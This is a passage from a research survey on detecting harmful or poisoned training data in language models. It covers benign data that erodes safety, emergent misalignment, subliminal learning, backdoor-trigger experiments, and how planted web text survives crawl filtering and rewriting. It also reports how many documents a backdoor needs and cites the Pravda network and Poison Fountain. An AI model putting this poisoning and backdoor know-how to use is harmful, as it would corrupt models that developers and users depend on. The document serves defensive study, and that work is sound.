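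Nobody counted the wrong labels, so this case, like other finds in real data, can't provide a detection rate. The retraining results also cover only one behaviour in one model family. Xiao and Aranguri also applied the clustering to OLMo 3 7B and found that preference training had raised the rate of harmful answers to a group of role-play prompts from 39.3% to 70.0%. They didn't retrain that model to confirm the cause.

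### Benign examples that weaken safety

Training data can also make a model less safe even when no label is wrong. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, studied Alpaca and Dolly, two public sets of ordinary requests and answers. They first removed openly harmful examples with a keyword search. Then they ranked the remaining examples by how closely their gradients or hidden states resembled those of known harmful ones, and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on the top 100. This table shows the attack success rate, which was 0% before fine-tuning.

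| Training data | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random examples | 13.0% | 8.2% |
| 100 chosen by hidden states | 71.0% | 31.8% |
| 100 chosen by gradients | 66.5% | 53.3% |
| Whole data set | 34.6% | 44.8% |

Fine-tuning on 100 openly harmful examples gave 65.8%, so the chosen Alpaca examples did about as much damage. Many of the Alpaca examples were lists, bullet-point answers or maths questions.

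The gradient ranking worked only after He and colleagues subtracted each example's similarity to refusals of the same harmful requests, a change that matters for detectors in general. When they ranked examples by similarity to harmful answers alone, as the standard gradient-similarity score does, the 100 lowest-ranked Alpaca examples raised the attack success rate to 53.1% and the 100 highest-ranked ones to 46.6%. On Dolly, the lowest-ranked examples gave 47.9% and the highest-ranked 4.9%, so a developer who deleted the top of that list would have kept the more damaging examples. With the subtraction, the top 100 Alpaca examples gave 66.5% and the bottom 100 gave 3.8%.

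In *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025) got similar results with a score based on self-influence, the measure that Koh and Liang used to find flipped labels. They fine-tuned the same model on 100 benign outliers and had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of its answers from 1 to 5. The average was 3.47 for Alpaca and 3.71 for Dolly, compared with 1.13 and 1.21 for random examples. In a test with flipped labels, a high self-influence score on a correctly labelled example counts as a false alarm, but these results show that a developer may still want to remove such an example.

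Several later studies confirm that benign data can do this to newer models. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports an attack success rate of 75.4% for an instruction-tuned Llama 3 model after fine-tuning on 100 benign Alpaca examples. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that harmfulness rose substantially with every random seed tried, although by varying amounts. *DataShield* (2026) attributes the problem to a general rise in compliance, in which training a model to do what users ask also makes it more likely to comply with harmful requests. This may help explain why the models in Pan and colleagues' tests gave so many unsafe answers after training on benign data alone.

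The effect isn't universal. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on tasks with checkable answers, such as maths and science questions. Harmfulness generally rose in the first two passes through the data and then fell. By the end, both 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as before fine-tuning, one smaller model was safer, and only the smallest was more harmful on average.

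Vishnubhotla and colleagues also found that models trained to answer multiple-choice questions sometimes replied to harmful requests with a single letter, and that the safety classifier Llama Guard marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. A tester who relied on those labels could mistake harmless training examples that made the model incoherent for examples that made it dangerous.

### Filtering a million ordinary examples

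Reddy and colleagues looked for examples in the Tulu 3 tuning set that weaken a model's safety. They removed the 20% whose gradients were most similar to those of known unsafe answers and trained three small models on the rest. For comparison, they instead removed the 20% that a language-model judge rated least safe. The table shows how often an automated jailbreak succeeded, averaged over three training runs.

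| Model | All of Tulu 3 | 20% removed by judge | 20% removed by gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 47.3% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38% | 39% | 30% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 48% | 46% | 41% |

The judge's choices made almost no difference, although a similar judge had worked well on OLMo 2's preference data. This is probably because OLMo 2's bad pairs contained visibly harmful responses, while the examples that mattered in Tulu 3 looked ordinary. The gradient filter removed a disproportionate number of maths examples with error messages from failed code, and many word problems solved step by step in prose. Reddy and colleagues call these patterns suggestive but don't claim that they cause the problem. The filter deleted nearly 188,000 examples, many of which may have had no effect on safety.

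### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that training a model on one narrow kind of bad answer can make it misbehave on unrelated subjects, an effect they called emergent misalignment. As Reddy and colleagues describe the experiment, models trained to write insecure code without telling the user also began to give malicious advice and act deceptively in conversations unrelated to programming. Models trained on secure code didn't, and neither did models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes.

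The answers in the educational version still contain insecure code, and only the request is different. A detector that looks for insecure code would therefore flag both versions, although only one has the wider effect. A detector that looks for malicious advice would flag neither.

Reddy and colleagues tested whether gradients connect insecure code with the wider misbehaviour. They collected harmful answers unrelated to code from models trained on insecure code, as an auditor might, and compared the gradients of these answers with those of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples. The ROC-AUC for separating insecure from secure examples was 0.865 for a Mistral model but only 0.604 for a Qwen model. The Qwen result suggests that gradients may give only a weak clue when the harmful answers have nothing to do with code.

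*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that the misbehaviour also varies between test questions, and that a model's activations on a question before fine-tuning partly predict how badly it will answer afterwards. A tester who chooses questions that draw out little misbehaviour could therefore underestimate the effect of the training data.

### Subliminal learning

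In subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, the training examples have no visible connection to the behaviour they teach. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises their experiment. They told a language model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a second model on those numbers, and it sometimes expressed a fondness for cats too, greeting questions with "Purrfect!"

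Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also showed it in Qwen2.5-7B. Other researchers later found it in a small Gemma model. If the same thing happened with a harmful trait, the data would contain only lists of numbers, with no wrong numbers for a person or content classifier to find.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a common way to fine-tune a model with less compute by training a small set of added parameters. If this is right, the same numbers could change one model and leave another unaffected, depending on how developers train each model. The explanation is hard to check for the GPT models because OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its fine-tuning procedure.

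### Unsafe by origin or by effect

Injection tests define an unsafe example by its origin: it is unsafe if the tester added or corrupted it. The cases above suggest a definition by effect, in which examples are unsafe if training on them makes the model less safe. If $A(\theta)$ is the attack success rate, $D$ the training set and $\theta^*(D)$ the model trained on it, the effect of a group of examples $S$ is

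$$e(S)=A(\theta^*(D))-A(\theta^*(D\setminus S))$$

A positive value means that the model is safer without $S$.

Two detectors can rank in opposite orders under the two definitions. Suppose a tester injects 100 harmful examples, but 40 of them teach the model nothing it didn't already do, and 40 of the supposedly benign examples weaken its safety. Detector A flags exactly the injected examples, and detector B flags exactly the examples that do damage.

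| | Precision and recall by origin | Precision and recall by effect |
|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 100% | 60% |
| Detector B | 60% | 100% |

An injection test would favour A, although B would make the model safer. The 40 examples that the test counts as B's false alarms do cause harm, while 40 of the examples that A correctly detects make no difference to the model's safety.

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, measured how much the effects of harmful examples vary. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, which made about 45% of its answers to general questions misaligned. Then they removed different fifths of the data and retrained, with 12 runs for each fifth removed.

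| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random 20% | about 45% |
| 20% with the highest estimated influence | about 40% |
| 20% with the lowest estimated influence | almost 55% |
| 20% that WildGuard rated most harmful | no significant change |
| 20% that WildGuard rated least harmful | about 47% |

All of these examples were bad advice, so a test that defined unsafe data by its origin would credit a detector equally for finding any of them. But removing the least influential ones made the model worse, presumably because the more influential ones then made up a larger share of the data. Even so, a model trained only on the least influential 5% gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, compared with up to 60% for the most influential 5%.

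Paulo and colleagues also mixed bad advice with an equal amount of good advice. WildGuard identified the bad advice almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998, while the influence scores reached 0.9171. Yet filtering by influence changed the retrained model's behaviour at least as much as filtering with WildGuard did. They describe the two methods as equally good in one sentence and influence as better in the next, but in either case WildGuard's much higher detection score didn't make it a more effective filter.

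For some purposes, it is still right to define harmful data by its origin. A developer checking whether someone tampered with the data learns nothing from finding a maths problem that happens to weaken refusals. Many developers would also want to delete instructions for a crime even if they had no effect on the current model, because another model might learn from them.

An example's effect also depends on the model and training procedure. When Paulo and colleagues estimated influence with different models, the rankings agreed only moderately for bad advice about cars, with correlations mostly between 0.3 and 0.6. For career and educational advice, some correlations were negative. Repeated runs with the same model had much higher correlations, from 0.75 to 0.85. A list of examples that are unsafe for one model may therefore be a poor guide for another, whereas the record of which examples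 a tester injected is the same for every model.

To check whether a detector's apparent false alarms contribute to a model's unsafe behaviour, testers can remove the highest-ranked benign examples, leave the injected ones in place, and retrain. They can then compare the result with removing the same number of benign examples at random. Testers remove a group because the effect of a single example would usually be smaller than the chance variation between training runs.

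Removing the injected examples that a detector missed might change nothing, because the other injected examples are enough to teach the behaviour. To measure their effect, the tester should instead train a model on the benign data plus only the missed examples. If this model is as safe as one trained on the benign data alone, the missed examples did little harm in that setting, even though missing them lowered the detector's recall.

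## Observations of poisoning on the open web

The harmful examples in OLMo 2's preference data got there by accident. Some people also try to poison language models on purpose, usually by publishing text for developers to collect. This mainly threatens pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, when a model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of documents, mostly web pages.

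To confirm a case of poisoning, an investigator would need evidence that someone planted the text deliberately, that a developer trained a model on it, and that the model changed as a result. All three are hard to establish for text found on the web. In an injection test, the tester knows the first two because they added the examples themselves.

### From a web page to a training set

Many developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They extract the plain text and discard most of it with filters, so planted text may disappear before training begins. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often comments planted under other people's web pages would get through. They split the probability into three parts:

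$$P(\text{included}) = P(\text{injectable}) \times P(\text{captured} \mid \text{injectable}) \times P(\text{not filtered} \mid \text{captured, injectable})$$

A page is injectable if an outsider can add text to it, and the text is captured if it remains after extraction. Graf and colleagues avoided harming real sites by replacing the comments in archived copies of pages. They then applied the filters used to build Dolma 3, the pretraining data for OLMo 3.

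| Step | Share that gets through |
|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% |
| Text extraction keeps the planted comment | 71.9% |
| The page passes rules on length, repetition and symbols | 28.8% |
| The page passes the English-language filters | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |
| All steps together | 0.13% |

For comparison, Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. The 0.13% estimate assumes that an attacker could comment on every page that has comments, but a separate count by Graf and colleagues found that only about 23% of such pages accepted comments without an account. Counting only those pages would lower the estimate to about 0.03%, and protections against automated posting would lower it further.

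The three filters together removed 94.5% of the captured pages with planted comments and 92.8% of the pages with ordinary comments. They removed pages for low quality, and the poison had little effect, so the 94.5% can't be read as a detector's recall. The planted comments that survive are therefore short passages in otherwise acceptable documents, much like the hidden material that guardrail models missed in An and colleagues' tests.

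Graf and colleagues also checked online advertisements, which let outsiders put text on many sites at once. They found no text advertisements among more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl. Most advertisements load only when a browser runs the page's scripts, and Common Crawl doesn't run them.

### Which kinds survive rewriting

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. To test the effect of this rewriting, Graf and colleagues planted four kinds of poison in pages that had passed the filters, then had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

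| Planted text | Share that survived |
|---|---|
| Random characters after a trigger | 1.2% |
| Repeated instructions after a trigger | 1.0% |
| A harmful answer after a trigger | 6.7% for the trigger, 70.0% for the answer |
| A claim that one company or product is better than another | 65.3% |

Rewriting removed almost all of the artificial-looking text but kept most of the fluent claims. In the third kind of poison, it usually removed the trigger but kept the harmful answer, so an intended backdoor became an ordinary harmful example. A content classifier might still find it, but a detector that looks for triggers probably wouldn't.

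A tester who puts poison directly into the final training set skips all these steps. That is reasonable for conversations that a developer buys from a contractor and uses with little filtering. For web data, it can give the wrong picture of which detector is needed. If a share $s$ of the planted examples survives processing and a detector then finds a share $r$ of those, the share that reaches the model is

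$$s(1-r)$$

Suppose a detector misses all the random characters but finds 90% of the comparative claims. After rewriting, 1.2% of the random characters would reach the model, compared with 6.5% of the claims. The claims would still be the larger problem, even though the detector catches most of them. An ordinary injection test would measure only the detector's recall, which is 0% for the random characters and 90% for the claims.

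Testers could instead plant the examples in raw web pages, run the whole pipeline, and score the detector on whatever survives. The result would apply only to that pipeline. Graf and colleagues give the same warning about their own estimates.

Text that reaches the training set may still have little effect on the finished chatbot. Graf and colleagues pretrained small models on text that was 0.1% poison, such as claims that Boeing is better than Airbus. The largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, chose the promoted side in 71.5% of comparisons, up from 52.5% without poison. After fine-tuning on ordinary chat and safety data, the poisoned model chose it in 54.0% of comparisons and the unpoisoned model in 51.3%. They used only 20 held-out comparisons for each pair of companies or products, so the remaining gap could be due to chance.

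### How many documents are enough?

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, studied how the amount of poison needed changes with model size. The researchers, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and gave them a simple backdoor meant to make the model produce gibberish when its input contains a trigger.

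The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the text for a standard 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-parameter one. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the backdoor worked, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

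In this controlled experiment, the researchers placed the documents directly in the training data. They didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the further training that turns a pretrained model into a chatbot, and they state that they haven't demonstrated a complete attack. In a related test, continued training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor.

Later accounts sometimes leave this out. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* claims that attackers need only post 250 documents online to create a backdoor in a model of any size. If Graf and colleagues' estimates applied to those documents, only about ten would survive extraction and filtering, far fewer than the 100 that failed to create a backdoor. Rewriting would then remove nearly all gibberish of this kind.

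The experiment gives testers a reason to report the number of injected examples as well as the injection rate. The rate is needed to calculate precision, which would be tiny at 0.00016%. The number shows whether enough poison remains after filtering to teach the behaviour. If $n$ poisoned documents reach a detector with recall $r$, it misses $n(1-r)$ of them:

| Poisoned documents | Missed at 60% recall | Missed at 90% recall |
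|---|---|---|
| 250 | 100 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 400 | 100 |
| 5,000 | 2,000 | 500 |

In Souly and colleagues' setting, a detector with 90% recall would probably stop an attack that used 250 or 1,000 poisoned documents, but not one that used 5,000. The three attacks could have the same injection rate if their training sets differed in size.

The threshold between 100 and 250 documents applies to one simple behaviour and may not hold for others. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports experiments in which a model's sensitivity to gibberish and language-switching poison depended on its size and how far training had progressed. A false claim about a well-known subject may also need more documents than a trigger that appears nowhere else, because the claim has to compete with accurate text.

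### Retrieved text is not training data

Many chatbots search the web when they answer a question. The pages they find become part of the input for that answer and don't change the model's parameters. A chatbot can therefore repeat a false claim from a web page even if no developer has trained a model on that page.

Schneier's post *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who published an invented ranking of technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs. Within 24 hours, leading chatbots were repeating it. Pretraining and releasing a model takes far longer than a day, so the chatbots must have retrieved the page, although the post's title refers to training data. Meduza (2025) also refers to training data in its headline, but the NewsGuard statement it quotes is about retrieved data.

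Removing such a page from the search results solves the problem for retrieval and doesn't require a detector of unsafe training data. To test whether training had an effect, an investigator can turn off the search function or use an open model that has none. They can also compare models trained before and after the text appeared.

### The Pravda network

The best-known suspected poisoning attempt is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) cites a figure of 3.6 million articles from the network in 2024.

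The network's publishing campaign is well documented, but its aim is an inference. The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, argues that the network is trying to influence language models. However, its account in *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, refers only to a "potential intent".

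*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, found 37 English-language Pravda articles in Common Crawl in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Each monthly release of Common Crawl contains about 2 billion pages, so even if all 40,000 articles were in one release, they would make up only 0.002% of it. Their share of the pages on a narrow subject could be much higher.

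DFRLab concludes that training data have "already been compromised", but a page in Common Crawl may never be used to train a model. The developers of TildeOpen, for example, excluded Pravda domains from their training data. Such a blocklist excludes only known domains, and because the Pravda network republishes material from elsewhere, the same text may still enter the training data through other sites.

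DFRLab couldn't test whether a model had learned from the Pravda pages because it used Llama 3.1 405B Base, whose training data end in December 2023, before most of the pages existed. Instead, it gave the model the opening sentences of older texts and checked whether the model could reproduce the rest. The model reproduced an article from the Russian state outlet RT almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023.

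The model didn't reproduce anything from Reliable Russian News, a site from another Russian operation, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of its pages. DFRLab infers that the pages probably weren't in the training data. That is possible, but models also learn from many texts that they can't reproduce, so the test is better at confirming that a text was in the data than at ruling it out.

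NewsGuard reported in 2025 that chatbots repeated the Pravda network's false claims in 33% of answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* reports an audit of 416 answers from four chatbots in April 2025. Only 5% supported a false claim, and 8% linked to a Pravda site. The links appeared almost entirely in answers to narrow questions that few reliable sources cover, so the paper attributes them to gaps in the available information. It also criticises NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions and for mixing answers that repeated a claim with answers that identified it as disinformation.

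Thirteen questions are too few to estimate reliably how often chatbots repeat Russian propaganda. A link to a Pravda page is evidence that the chatbot retrieved the page, and neither audit isolates an effect of training. The Washington think tank FDD (2026) also measured citations in its study of state-aligned media, partly because there is no universal standard for measuring bias in a model's answers.

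### State media as a comparison

The evidence of an effect is stronger for ordinary state media, which governments publish mainly for human readers. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues found that 1.64% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open training collection, matched Chinese state-coordinated media. The share was as high as 24% among documents that mention political leaders or institutions.

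They also trained Llama-2-13b further on this kind of material. After training on as few as 6,400 documents, the model gave a more pro-government answer than the original in nearly 80% of comparisons in Chinese. Human annotators also compared commercial models' answers in Chinese and English, and rated the Chinese answer as more favourable to China in 75.3% of comparisons. The training experiment shows that such text can change a model, but the result from commercial models is only a correlation, since Chinese and English training data differ in many other ways.

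The mix of state media in training data can also change without anyone planting text. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, studied FineWeb, a filtered version of Common Crawl. Among its English pages from state media, the share from government-controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The latest jump happened mainly because independent public broadcasters blocked web crawlers. State media as a whole made up 0.19% of FineWeb's English pages in 2025 but 17.8% of its Uyghur pages.

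A detector can't tell from a text whether the publisher meant to influence a model, and a developer may want to limit state media in its training data whatever the intent. But if testers count all state media as poison, they are measuring how well a detector recognises it, which is a different task from finding deliberate attacks.

### Poison Fountain and Nightshade

Poison Fountain launched in January 2026 with the explicit aim of sabotaging AI models. Futurism writes that its members work for major US AI companies, a claim that comes from a source in an earlier report by The Register. The project asks website owners to link to corrupted pages so that AI companies' crawlers will collect them, according to SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data*.

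These reports document attempted poisoning, but they don't establish that a developer trained on the pages or that a deployed model got worse. A crawler's visit wouldn't establish either, because the developer could still filter the pages out.

*Anti-AI in the Wild*, a paper from November 2026, examines the filtering stage by comparing text and code from Poison Fountain with FineWeb and with The Stack, a collection of computer code. Most of Poison Fountain's text is written in the style of technical documentation, so the comparison also includes 2,000 genuine technical documents of similar length to control for style.

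Segre's *Enverinar la IA* describes Nightshade as a tool that researchers in Chicago presented in 2023 to help artists protect their work from unauthorised use in training. It changes an image in ways that people can't see but that can make a model confuse a dog with a cat. Artists who publish such images are trying to disrupt training, but showing that they affected a deployed model would require evidence that the developer had trained on enough altered images and that those images caused the model's mistakes.

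Checking a training set by eye probably wouldn't reveal how many of these images it contains, since the human checkers in Zeng and colleagues' experiment missed most input-only changes.

### Why field observations can't give a recall

As of December 2026, there seems to be no publicly confirmed case in which someone planted web text, a developer trained on it, and it measurably changed a deployed model. ITPro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning*, published that month, supports its warnings with experiments such as the 250-document study. Such an attack could have succeeded without being noticed, because companies rarely publish their training data and a backdoor would stay hidden until someone used its trigger.

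Even a confirmed case wouldn't provide a complete list of the poisoned examples. Suppose investigators know of $k$ poisoned pages in a training set, another $u$ are unknown, and a detector finds $f_k$ of the known pages and $f_u$ of the unknown ones. Its recall is

$$r = \frac{f_k+f_u}{k+u}$$

Investigators can measure only $f_k/k$, the share of known poisoned pages that a detector finds. If it finds 36,000 of 40,000 known pages, that share is 90%. But if there are another 40,000 unknown poisoned pages and it finds none of them, its true recall is 45%. Such an overestimate is likely, because investigators find the most conspicuous poison first and a detector may rely on the same clues. Checking the detector's other flags by hand wouldn't reveal the pages that both the investigators and the detector had missed.

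Testers can still run an injection test with poison from the web by collecting pages directly from a source such as Poison Fountain, adding them to raw web data, and recording which ones they added. They can then measure a detector's exact recall on material that someone made to damage models, rather than on examples they invented themselves. The test does not cover poison from attackers whom nobody has identified.
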